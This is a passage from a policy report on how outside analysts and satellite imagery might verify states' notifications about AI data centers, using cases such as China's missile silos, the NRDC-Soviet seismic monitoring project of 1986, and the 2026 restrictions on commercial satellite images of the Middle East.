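However, the United States is China's rival, so its confirmation is not neutral evidence. Republicans in Congress quickly cited the silos as a reason to modernize American nuclear weapons faster. The private analysts are not obviously neutral either. Most of them work for American organizations, and Lewis sat on an advisory board to the US Secretary of State from 2022 to 2025. Their case is stronger than the Pentagon's mainly because anyone, including a Chinese analyst, can buy the same images and check them for turbines.

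China has never clearly confirmed or denied that the fields contain missile silos. Two days after the Yumen story, the editor of the state-owned Global Times urged the government to do neither (*Global Times' WashPost-quoted researcher amateur to say suspected silos are for DF-41 (2021)*). The Foreign Ministry told the Associated Press that it was not aware of the situation at Hami. In January 2022 Fu Cong, the ministry's head of arms control, said he had read conflicting reports about silos and wind generators and could not confirm any of them, according to *Missile Silos or Wind Turbines?* (2022). In December 2025 a ministry spokesman was asked about the loaded silos and did not address the details, The Edge Singapore reported.

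The nearest thing to an admission came in July 2026, when Cui Daohu, an engineering officer in China's missile force, said in a Chinese state television documentary that his unit built missile positions and that each one allowed China to deploy more strategic weapons. RT (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that Cui did not name the type of missile. RT thought the description fitted the DF-5, an older missile for which China is also building silos elsewhere, so Cui may not have meant Yumen or Hami. The Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list nevertheless announced in its headline, *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), that China had admitted what was in the silos.

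Lewis and Eveleth were less successful at inferring what they could not see. They thought the silos were probably for the DF-41, a newer missile than the DF-31. The Global Times editor called Lewis an amateur for this, arguing there was no point in putting a solid-fueled, road-mobile missile in a silo. If the Pentagon is right that the silos are for the DF-31, the analysts named the wrong missile and the editor's objection was also wrong, because the DF-31 is solid-fueled and was designed for mobile launchers too.

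Lewis also leaned strongly toward the theory that China was building a "shell game", in which it would move a few missiles among many silos so that an attacker could not tell which to hit. The United States once planned 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles on this principle. Eveleth was neutral. Four and a half years later, the question was still open, because a hundred or so missiles in 320 silos would fit either a shell game or silos that China was still filling.

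Images of the silos also don't show what China intends, because they are compatible with several competing accounts. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) writes that many in Washington believe China has broken with its old policy of keeping a minimal deterrent and is sprinting toward parity with the United States. Zhang interprets Chinese sources as showing that the size of the force has always depended on who the leaders judged their main adversary to be. In its white paper, China states that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race", according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

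### China's tunnels and the 3,000 warheads, 2011

Ten years earlier, a less careful study of China's nuclear forces had attracted almost as much attention. In November 2011 The Washington Post described the work of Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, and his students. They had spent three years studying the tunnels in which China hides its missiles, using satellite images, Chinese military documents, blog posts and even a television drama about missile troops. The study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, when the usual estimates ran from 80 to 400. Karber said that neither he nor anyone else outside China knew the real number, but many readers took the study as support for 3,000.

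The tunnels are real. Chinese state media have reported 5,000 km of them and shown trucks carrying missiles through them, according to ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*. But the length of the tunnels is weak evidence of how many warheads are inside, since a country with few missiles has the most reason to hide them well.

The warhead figure had a much weaker basis. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced the high numbers in the Chinese material to an internet post from the mid-1990s that had no credible source. Other writers had copied the number from one another, so a reader who found it in several places might have thought several people had confirmed it, when there was only one claim.

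Kristensen took a different approach to challenging the estimate, calculating how much plutonium 3,000 warheads would require. At 3 to 4 kg each, they would need 9 to 12 tonnes. Outside experts thought China had made about 2 tonnes, enough for 500 to 670 warheads at most. His organization's own estimate was about 240 warheads. Because the supply of plutonium limits the number of warheads, Kristensen did not need to know what was in the tunnels. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning when it estimates Huawei's chip production from the supply of memory.

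China publishes no warhead count, so the estimates can't be checked directly, but later ones strongly favor the critics. The Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, nine years after the study. If China had had 3,000 warheads in 2011 and kept them, that figure would have missed more than 90% of them. The Pentagon then put the total in the low 600s through 2024, after the fastest expansion in China's history. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives about 600, but Kristensen was one of the original critics, so the Pentagon figures are the more independent check.

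### The cotton mill at Hasakah, 2011

The same month, the Associated Press reported that UN nuclear inspectors suspected a complex at Hasakah in northeastern Syria because its layout resembled plans for a uranium enrichment plant. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, had supplied those plans to Libya. The inspectors also knew of letters between Khan and a Syrian official, and they thought a building that Israel bombed in Syria in 2007 had very likely been a reactor. But the agency also reported that the Hasakah complex appeared to be a working cotton-spinning plant and that the inspectors had no sign of nuclear work there.

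Within days, Lewis and other open-source analysts had shown that the factory was a spinning mill and always had been. They checked its history as well as the satellite images. German contractors had built it around 1980, long before Khan sold Libya his plans. No one has since found an enrichment plant at the site.

The resemblance understandably misled people. An enrichment plant and a spinning mill both contain long rows of identical spinning machines, so both need a very large hall with a steady temperature and a reliable power supply. From above, little is visible except the roof, the smaller buildings around it and the parking lot.

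Secret enrichment plants are also extremely rare compared with factories. Suppose a region has 1,000 large industrial halls, one of which is a secret enrichment plant. If that plant matches the known design and 2 percent of the ordinary halls match it by chance, an analyst who checked every hall would find 21 matches, of which only one, or less than 5 percent, would be the enrichment plant. The letters from Khan justified a closer look at Syria, but they did not identify this building.

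An analyst looking for hidden data centers would have the same problem, because far more large buildings with cooling equipment are factories or cold stores than secret AI sites.

### The Sakkanmol missile base, 2018

On November 12, 2018, Joseph Bermudez, Victor Cha and Lisa Collins published a report on Sakkanmol, a North Korean base for short-range missiles, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They had located 13 of an estimated 20 undeclared North Korean missile bases, including Sakkanmol. The New York Times covered the report that day under a headline containing the phrase "great deception". Its reporters contrasted the bases with North Korea's offer, during talks with the Trump administration, to dismantle a different launch site.

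Critics objected to the word "deception". Hardly anyone disputed that the Sakkanmol base existed, and South Korea's presidential office said the South Korean and US governments already knew about it. At the Singapore summit in June 2018, Kim Jong Un had signed a statement promising to "work toward" denuclearization, but he had not agreed to close missile bases, stop making missiles or provide a list of sites. Leon Sigal, a specialist on North Korea, also pointed out that the main image of the base dated from March 29, more than two months before the summit.

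The critics were right about the Singapore statement. UN Security Council resolutions did forbid North Korea's ballistic missile program, but North Korea had been defying them openly for years. The CSIS analysts had said only that a final agreement would presumably have to cover such bases. But their word "undeclared" suggests a duty to declare, which made the misunderstanding more likely. North Korea's tests of new short-range missiles in May 2019 confirmed that its missile program was continuing, but not that Kim had promised to stop it.

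North Korea could also have questioned who was behind the report. Six months earlier, CSIS's Korea program had announced a research partnership with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyzes satellite images. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues) describes such partnerships as useful partly because think tanks can share unclassified analysis with allies and even adversaries. An adversary might well see the arrangement as a way for US intelligence to publish under another name.

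### How such errors come to light

If State B relied on outside analysts to check State A's AI notifications, it would need a different safeguard against each of these three errors.

Misidentification, as at Hasakah, is the easiest error to correct if the location is public, because other analysts can study the same roof and someone who helped build the site may be willing to talk. Epoch AI caught its own misidentification at Microsoft's Wisconsin site, where it had mistaken dry condensers for cooling towers. B's main risk is acting before the error is corrected. The correction took days at Hasakah, but the shelters at Yumen hid the silos for months.

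Adding more analysts does not help when they all repeat one weak document, as happened with the Chinese warhead numbers. It can even do harm, because each repetition looks like new corroboration. B would have to trace each figure back to its origin, as Kulacki did. Many of the chip counts in circulation, such as SemiAnalysis's 50,000 for DeepSeek, can be traced only as far as a private source or a paid model.

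The argument over Sakkanmol was about what North Korea had promised, so no image could have settled it. The dispute over permits for xAI's turbines was similar. Ulrich and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which is gathering the relevant information, from verification, which is judging whether a state has complied. They argue that outsiders can contribute to monitoring but that only the governments in an agreement can verify compliance.

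That would be a sensible division of labor for A and B. An analyst could report a 300 MW data center at an address missing from A's declarations, and the two governments would then argue about whether the agreement covered it. B's government might still judge the case unfairly, because it might want a scandal or want to avoid one. But the analysts would stay out of that argument, where their images are of no use.

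### Whether famous finds are a fair sample

These four cases can't provide an error rate, because they are well known for being spectacular successes or embarrassing mistakes. Analysts rarely publish searches that found nothing or suspicions they dropped. They also tend to look where a tip or an earlier discovery has made a find more likely, as Eveleth could because the shelters at Jilantai were already known. The Federation of American Scientists warned readers about confirmation bias even as it grew more confident in the silo findings.

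Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, examines the private analysts who track nuclear programs in *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022). She values their wide range of skills and their freedom to share findings. But anyone can join, from former weapons inspectors to hobbyists, and there are no common standards of training or quality control. Mistakes can spread quickly and leave governments spending time disproving them. Ulrich and colleagues also warn that many groups work on very small budgets and may lack the expertise to process raw satellite data properly.

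Zegart's assessment suggests that B should choose individual analysts with good records instead of trusting the field as a whole. Lewis, for example, took the correct position on both Hasakah and Yumen. But even his record is hard to score, because nobody has a complete list of his claims or the sites he has examined.

An experiment avoids the problem because the researcher knows the right answers and counts every miss. Richard Marcum and colleagues ran one at the University of Missouri in 2017, mainly to test software. A neural network and human analysts searched the same area, about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China, for anti-aircraft missile launch sites. Both identified the sites with about 90 percent accuracy, but the analysts took 60 hours on average and the software took 42 minutes.

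Ninety percent is a good score, but the task was much easier than most that B would set. These launch sites have a distinctive layout, the analysts knew what they were looking for, and China had not disguised the sites. In a comparable test for AI, data centers would be mixed with factories, warehouses and bitcoin mines, and the analysts would not know how many of each to expect. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test with human analysts.

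## Private seismologists accepted by two states, 1986

The analysts in these nuclear cases worked from a distance, and the countries they studied had not invited them. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental nonprofit that opposed nuclear testing, did get an invitation, and it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. This agreement is the closest precedent for what State B needs, because a private body checked what one rival said about itself with both rivals' permission.

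### Small tests, earthquakes and muffled explosions

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A 1974 treaty limited the yield (explosive power) of underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet testing and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed to test new warheads and that nobody could verify the Soviet halt.

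Underground explosions send out seismic waves, as earthquakes do. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained that a monitoring network must detect a signal and identify its cause. On August 1, 1986, while the Soviet Union had halted nuclear testing, the ground shook near its Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. According to Smith in *Geosciences*, data from stations in the region could not establish whether this was a test, but data from more distant stations showed that it was an earthquake.

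It can remain unclear for decades whether an explosion was nuclear. In September 1979 an array of seismometers in Norway picked up an explosion in Kazakhstan, about 4,000 km away, while waves from a distant earthquake were also arriving. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who helped arrange the NRDC project, described the explosion in 2013 as 500 tons of chemical explosive. But *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) calls it a small nuclear test. Both accounts give its strength as half a kiloton.

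A cheater could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavern. Opponents of a test ban claimed that this could weaken the signal 300-fold. According to Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), who interviewed Soviet participants in the NRDC project, an American experiment in 1966 weakened it about 60-fold and a Soviet one in 1976 about 30-fold. Muffling worked less well at high frequencies, so the project's seismologists wanted instruments that could record them.

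### How NRDC got permission

Two people had the idea independently. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy who advised Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel in October 1985 that a private group might check the Soviet halt, since Washington would not. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, had first thought of putting seismometers around the Nevada Test Site to expose secret American tests. He recalls in Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) that he realized nobody would fund a project that seemed to favor the Soviet Union. A colleague then suggested monitoring both countries.

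Three Western organizations sent people to a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, but only the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) could go ahead with seismic monitoring. The Reagan administration was unlikely to let the US Geological Survey take part, and an international group of parliamentarians would proceed only if the United States stopped nuclear testing too. NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed their agreement on May 28.

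NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and its funding came from American foundations, individual donors and the public. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the project's first-year cost at $2.4 million. The Soviet side built the facilities for the permanent stations in Kazakhstan.

Neither government gave the project its full backing. Before the workshop, NRDC had briefed the US State Department, whose deputy secretary replied by letter, neither endorsing nor opposing the plan. The US government later issued an export license in little more than a week. On the Soviet side, Cochran said in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that Velikhov had obtained approval for the basic idea before signing. In 2026, Cochran recalled that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed.

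When the American team reached Moscow in July with 20 tons of equipment, it learned it did not have permission to travel to the test area. Cochran and Velikhov then signed a memorandum stating that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research", and the Soviet authorities let the team go. Many members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, still disliked such one-sided openness. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had answered "Sorry boss, they are already here!" when Gorbachev asked him whether the project should continue.

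### Sealed instruments and seven-day visas

The joint team opened its first station at Karkaralinsk, in Kazakhstan, on July 9, 1986. By the end of August it had two more, at Bayanaul and Karasu. The three stations formed a triangle around the Semipalatinsk test site, each about 200 km away. The Americans could not enter the site itself. The project did not cover Novaya Zemlya, but seismologists could monitor that site well from Norway, according to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025).

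The Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987, and insisted that staff switch off the stations during each test. A military officer flew to each station a few days beforehand, and the staff shut down and sealed the instruments. The staff could restart the instruments once an officer returned the day after the test, but the restarts came late, partly because it was hard to get the team back to the stations. By April 20, the stations had been off about half the time since testing resumed.

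Cochran replied that the project was meant to show that seismologists could catch secret tests, so it did not need to record announced ones. The Soviet Union had not previously announced its tests, but because of the shutdowns, NRDC now received formal notice of each one in advance. His reply holds for a demonstration of the technology, but under a real ban the host could order a shutdown and then test, unless the treaty treated the shutdown itself as a violation.

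The US government obstructed the other half of the project. In July 1986 Cochran expected a Soviet team in Nevada by November, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. The team came to the United States in November, but the government would not let it visit the proposed station sites unless it first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX. This American method uses a cable in a nearby hole to measure the speed of a test's shock wave, from which the yield is estimated. The administration wanted the Soviet government to accept CORRTEX for checking the 150-kiloton limit.

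The Soviet side refused the US government's conditions, so its seismologists got only seven days. They stayed in California and chose the Nevada stations using slides, rock samples and geological maps. In early 1987 the US government set the same conditions for three Soviet seismologists whom NRDC had invited for two months. Cochran complained that his team had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than its Soviet colleagues had in the United States.

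Officials in Washington disagreed about the project. NRDC reported "quiet encouragement and assistance" from inside the executive branch, while Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticized it. *Listening For The Bomb* (Schrag, 1989) studies the American response without treating a government as one rational person. The administration eventually granted the visas, and the Nevada network began work in early 1988, with stations at Nelson and Troy Canyon in Nevada and at Deep Springs in California.

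### What the stations recorded

The seismologists first measured the background noise, which limits how weak an explosion they can detect. The noise was much lower in boreholes up to 100 meters deep than at the surface. They then set off three chemical explosions for each network, with charges of 10 or 20 tons. They knew the size, place and time of each explosion, so they could check the stations' readings against those facts. The stations recorded every explosion clearly.

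Amramina and Pilipenko report that three stations 200 to 300 km from a test site could detect an explosion of about 10 tons, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima yield, and locate it to within 3 to 5 km. If muffling weakened the signal 60-fold, a test of very roughly 600 tons would look like a 10-ton explosion, so the stations could probably still detect it. But the stations also recorded explosions at mines near Semipalatinsk, so detecting a signal that weak would not show that it came from a nuclear test.

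Two minutes before a scheduled explosion in Kazakhstan, the seismograph began to move, and many of those present thought the blast had gone off early. H. Eissler, a seismologist from the University of California, San Diego, quickly recognized the signal as a distant earthquake. The explosion took place on schedule.

The most important measurements for the dispute over past Soviet tests showed that seismic waves fade less in the rock under Kazakhstan than in the rock under Nevada. An explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore produces waves more than twice as large as an equal explosion in Nevada. An analyst who ignored this could mistake a legal 100-kiloton Soviet test for one of 200 kilotons or more.

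Cochran explained how the stations could help correct the error. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, and the stations in Kazakhstan could record their seismic waves. Waves fade equally in either direction along a path, so the recordings would show how to correct for fading when stations in Nevada recorded Soviet tests. The Soviet Union could use the same method to improve its estimates of American yields.

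The project was narrower than a real verification system. Cochran cited a 1986 study that called for 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, to monitor a ban on tests above one kiloton. NRDC had three stations, all around one site. Participants told Amramina and Pilipenko that most of the findings were not new to specialists, and the two conclude that the project's main achievement was to demonstrate publicly what seismology could already do.

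### From the House floor to official monitoring

The project affected American politics before it produced many results. On August 8, 1986, a month after the first station opened, Congressman Edward Markey showed its first seismogram in the House of Representatives. The House then voted to stop funding tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine, who worked on the measure for Markey, recalls that the vote surprised even campaigners for a test ban.

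NRDC itself says the House supported the measure because several influential moderates saw the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. The portable instruments had been running for only a month by then, so they can hardly have persuaded the House on technical grounds. The House gave up the measure in negotiations with the Senate two months later.

The two governments settled the dispute over yields themselves in 1988, when each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while specialists from both countries measured it. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), an arms-control blog, this made it possible to determine who had been right about the Soviet tests. American and Soviet specialists both concluded that the tests at Semipalatinsk had never exceeded 150 kilotons, according to Amramina and Pilipenko. Cochran had reported in 1987 that preliminary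 NRDC data were consistent with Soviet compliance, but this had not ended the dispute.

A protocol signed in June 1990 allowed on-site inspections and let each country use three seismic stations in the other's national network. Congress moved funding for the American side of the NRDC project to the Air Force, and in 1992 it forced a halt to US testing. Negotiators completed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

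It is hard to say how much of this the project caused, because much of its history comes from people who took part and the Cold War ended during the same years. The clearest link is to the House vote. The administration had also said that it wanted to test new warheads, an objection that seismic monitoring could not resolve.

### Soviet publicity and NRDC's own

The Reagan administration dismissed the Soviet halt as propaganda, and the project was open to the same charge. The Academy was a state body, and the *Los Angeles Times* article "Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union" (1986) described it as directed by the Soviet government. Cochran acknowledged in 2026 that Velikhov had used NRDC to promote glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness.

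NRDC called itself an "honest broker" between the two governments, but it also campaigned against testing and sought publicity for the project by arranging speeches and media tours.

Cochran's best defense was that the data were useful regardless of anyone's motives. He argued in 1987 that they would improve the US government's own ability to check the 150-kiloton limit. His argument is persuasive for the seismic data, because motives do not change an explosion's waves, but less so for the choice of what to show, because the host decided when the instruments ran.

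### Compared with today's AI analysts

| | NRDC and the Soviet Academy | Outside analysts of AI data centers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Scientists from both countries | Mostly Americans |
| Instruments and data | Joint stations and shared recordings | Images that anyone can buy, but some private data and methods |
| Question | Whether something exploded, where and how strongly | How much power a site has, which chips it holds and who uses them |
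| Ground truth | Explosions of known size | A few disclosures, mostly by owners |
| Consent | Both governments, with conditions | Usually none |

Americans and Soviets staffed the stations jointly, and *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), an account of the stations, has ten authors from the American side and six from the Soviet side. A government that doubted a recording could therefore ask one of its own seismologists who had helped run the station. The Chinese government has nobody in that position to ask about Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's campus at Horinger.

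When the US and Soviet governments sent experts to discuss how to detect underground tests in 1959, however, the experts interpreted the data along national lines, as Physics Today recounts. Those experts were advising negotiators, whereas the scientists of 1986 ran the same instruments. The Soviet scientists were also less free to speak than the Americans. Amramina (2021), in *A Common Language of the Earth*, a history of US-Soviet work in the earth sciences, found that Soviet participants had to deal carefully with the security services, so a Soviet signature on a joint paper did not prove that the signer freely agreed.

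The project's question was also much narrower than most questions about AI. The closest equivalent is how much power a declared data center can use, which is also a physical quantity. Chinese and American analysts could each estimate this for one site in each country, and the owners could then release meter readings. Analysts could use those readings to calibrate the cooling model, much as the chemical explosions were used to calibrate the seismic stations. Estimates of chips or training runs would be much harder to test this way, because owners would have to reveal more.

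Because AI analysts work without consent, China can't seal the camera on an American satellite whenever it installs new chips, the way Soviet officers sealed the seismometers. But working without consent also leaves the analysts with no instruments on the ground, and the state they study can more easily reject the result because it has no part in the work. SemiAnalysis did get inside Envision's data center in Ulanqab in September 2026, but that was a company tour, with no joint measurement.

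Consent in 1986 also depended heavily on Velikhov, who could speak to Gorbachev directly and was willing to act before he had every permission. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran write that the current governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists. They add that this could change, since few in 1985 predicted Gorbachev's reforms.

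## Withheld satellite images and the analysts' paymasters

Unlike NRDC, analysts of AI data centers don't need the host's consent. But they buy most of their high-resolution satellite images from a few companies, and a government with influence over those companies can cut off the supply. The analysts also depend on whoever pays their salaries. State B would want to know who supplies the images and who pays the analysts before relying on them, because State A might be able to stop the images or dismiss the findings as bought.

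### Afghanistan in 2001 and Ukraine in 2025

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph the country in high resolution. The Columbia Journalism Review article *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the Pentagon bought all of its available time over Afghanistan. The exclusive rights cost about $1.9 million a month and lasted about two months. During that time no newspaper could buy a sharp picture of the bombing, although the government had not ordered anyone to withhold one. The same purchase would be far more expensive today because the buyer would need deals with many operators in several countries.

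In the second case, the US withheld images from an ally. In March 2025 President Trump paused American aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the US had bought and shared. The suspension lasted only days, but CJR reports that it made other governments more interested in having their own satellites. B should draw the same lesson about depending on others for images if A, or a friend of A, offers to pay for the analysts' images.

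### The Middle East in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, killing about 175 people. Journalists concluded from satellite images and videos that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. Trump denied it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen". News organizations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

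Many of the images came from Planet, the California company whose daily pictures had helped reveal China's missile silos. Within a week of the strike, Planet began to restrict access to the images.

| Date in 2026 | What Planet did | Did Planet cite a US request? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 6 | Held new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days | No |
| March 11 | Extended the hold to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases | No |
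| April 4 | Withheld images taken since March 9 indefinitely | Yes |
| Early July | Reopened access to about 250,000 of the withheld images | Not applicable |
| November | Was again, or still, limiting images of the region | Yes |

In March, Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government but did not say whether officials had asked for the delay (Al-Monitor, 2026). Its April email to customers said the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images of the conflict indefinitely, according to a Reuters report (Shakil, 2026). Planet would still release some images case by case. The BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* reports that Planet declined to give the size of the blocked area, but journalists with access to its portal found that the area seemed to cover most of the Middle East, including Iraq,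 Lebanon, Israel and Gaza.

Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted images of parts of the Middle East, but told Gohd (2026), in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that its controls were not a response to "a specific U.S. government request". This is compatible with Planet's account if Vantor acted before the general request or didn't count it as specific. A third company, Satellogic, put Iran on a list of places where it limits ordinary commercial sales, according to isstracker.pl's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*.

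Planet's indefinite hold on the images lasted about three months. Кенер (2026), in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, reported on July 4 that the company had restored access, and SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported the same a day later. The United States resumed its attacks on July 7.

Reports from the autumn are harder to reconcile. On October 6, *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, from the American image reseller Apollo Mapping, told customers that the areas for which it could not deliver images had shrunk significantly in recent weeks. But Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on November 30 that Planet was limiting images at the US government's request, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon. Two days later, NEWSru's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают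 съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), citing The New York Times, also described the restrictions as ongoing. None of these reports makes clear whether Planet imposed new limits after July 7 or had never fully lifted the old ones. Either way, some restrictions were in force almost nine months after the first.

### What a hold would do to an AI notification

Planet's hold on images of the Gulf states covered some AI data centers, though nobody appears to have withheld an image because it showed one. One was Khazna's site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Krawec had used images to question a claim about steel structures. If the Emirates had notified another state in March 2026 that a data center had begun operating, an analyst who relied on Planet would have waited until July for images taken after March 8. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, the computing capacity of the world's largest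 site grows by almost half in that time.

The delay would still do less harm to analysts tracking data centers than it did to reporters covering the war. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, before competing accounts are settled. A data center takes many months to build and doesn't move. Analysts could later reconstruct when a roof or a row of coolers had appeared because Planet's satellites kept taking pictures during the hold, whereas an order to stop would have left a permanent gap in the record.

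Restrictions also affected places far from Iran. *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation that found gaps over Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and Edwards Air Force Base in California. Apollo Mapping also mentions parts of Europe and North America for which images cannot be delivered.

The California gap is the most relevant to AI, because it suggests that the US government can get American companies to withhold images of American sites. If A were the United States and wanted to hide the progress of a data center in Texas, it could ask them to withhold images of that site too. It would have little reason to hide Chinese data centers. Analysts who relied entirely on American images would then be able to check China's notifications better than America's, and China would have good reason not to accept them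 as neutral.

How much to worry that governments would abuse this power depends partly on how one interprets the 2026 restrictions. The official reason was that Iran might use the images to target American troops, and an Iranian drone had killed six of them in Kuwait. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies accepted that this justified a two-week delay but doubted that it justified an indefinite one. He guessed that the real cause was embarrassment over what the images had revealed.

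The timing fits his guess but doesn't prove it. Old images can still help an enemy, for instance by showing which radar a previous attack missed. But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran had other sources. A government that wanted to hide an AI data center could also cite security, since a large data center is a plausible military target. Outsiders would again struggle to tell whether the reason was sincere.

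### Orders, contracts and agreements

The US government didn't need to use shutter control, its formal power to order satellite companies to withhold images for national security. The power comes from the license that every American company operating imaging satellites has needed since 1992 from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Because the order goes to a satellite company and not to a newspaper, it largely avoids a First Amendment challenge over press freedom. According to CJR, the government has never formally invoked this power.

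Under rules adopted in 2020, any such restriction must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The government also acknowledged in those rules that restrictions achieve little when foreign satellites can take similar pictures. But the limits apply only to orders, and Planet described the April hold as voluntary, so the government didn't have to show that most of the Middle East was the smallest area necessary.

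Companies have a strong commercial reason to agree. Рудич reports that US defense and intelligence customers provide up to 59 percent of some operators' revenue. Planet's defense and intelligence business grew by more than 50 percent in 2025. An expert told the BBC that when companies with military contracts comply "voluntarily", commercial incentives can be the real reason. A company that refused might lose a contract without being threatened, so an outsider would find it almost impossible to prove pressure.

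Congress may make this informal influence more systematic. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). These companies include the main American suppliers, so the plan could affect most of the high-resolution images that AI analysts buy.

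A foreign state can also arrange for satellite companies to restrict images. In May 2024 Ukraine announced that it had signed a memorandum with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory, because Russia might exploit them. Ukraine had a good reason, but if A had something to hide, it could quietly sign similar agreements with the companies that supply B's analysts. An AI agreement could guard against this by forbidding both parties to seek restrictions on images of notified sites, and by requiring them to announce any wartime exception.

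### European images

Airbus, a European company, is the obvious substitute for American satellite images, and sells sharp ones for a few hundred dollars each. *New Lines Magazine* bought some for its investigation of Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran. Airbus would not tell CJR its policy on the region, and said only that it complies with sanctions, export controls and other rules. Buyers therefore have no public assurance that Airbus would refuse a request like the one Planet accepted.

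The European Union's free Sentinel-2 images helped fill the gap left by Planet. But they are too coarse to show individual cooling fans, so an analyst still has to buy sharper images to identify the cooling equipment.

The European Union has also agreed to a US request to delay the release of satellite images. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) describes a 24-hour delay on images "over the Gulf", but the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) covers only images of part of the Gulf of Oman from the Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites. The coordinates in its annex enclose roughly 105,000 square kilometers of open sea. The United States made the request on May 26, and the Council adopted the decision, which has no end date, on July 13.

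A one-day delay over water would not affect anyone studying a data center. The European procedure is also more open than Planet's, because the decision names the country that asked, the exact area and the length of the delay. An earlier case may have been less open. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* reported that Sentinel-2 images of the Red Sea seemed to have become unavailable to the public, apparently to protect ships from attack.

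Other countries are acquiring satellites, though these often depend on foreign partners. The Emirati company Space42 has five radar satellites that can show details as small as 25 centimeters, in darkness and through cloud. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, points out that Space42 built them with the Finnish company Iceye, so Finnish and EU export policy still matters. The UAE would also be an awkward supplier of images for checking its own data centers. A nonprofit called Common Space plans a satellite for journalists and aid workers that would be outside US control, but it still has to find a suitable country and raise the money.

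### Chinese images of American sites

China has many imaging satellites that the US government can't license or order to stop. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, warned that China could easily supply pictures of the areas where American companies were withholding theirs, NEWSru reports. During the war, the Chinese company MizarVision published detailed images of American military activity. On May 8 the United States sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese firms for providing satellite images to Iran.

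MizarVision's publications show that a Chinese company can study American facilities from above and release the results, but they covered military bases. Counting aircraft on a runway is much easier than estimating a data center's IT power, and there is no evidence that MizarVision has tried to do that. The sanctions would also complicate a joint project, because they probably prevent American analysts from buying MizarVision's images.

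Images from Chinese satellites would be most useful for checking American notifications, and vice versa, because neither government has much reason to protect the other's sites. But each side would then be relying on pictures it might suspect its rival of altering.

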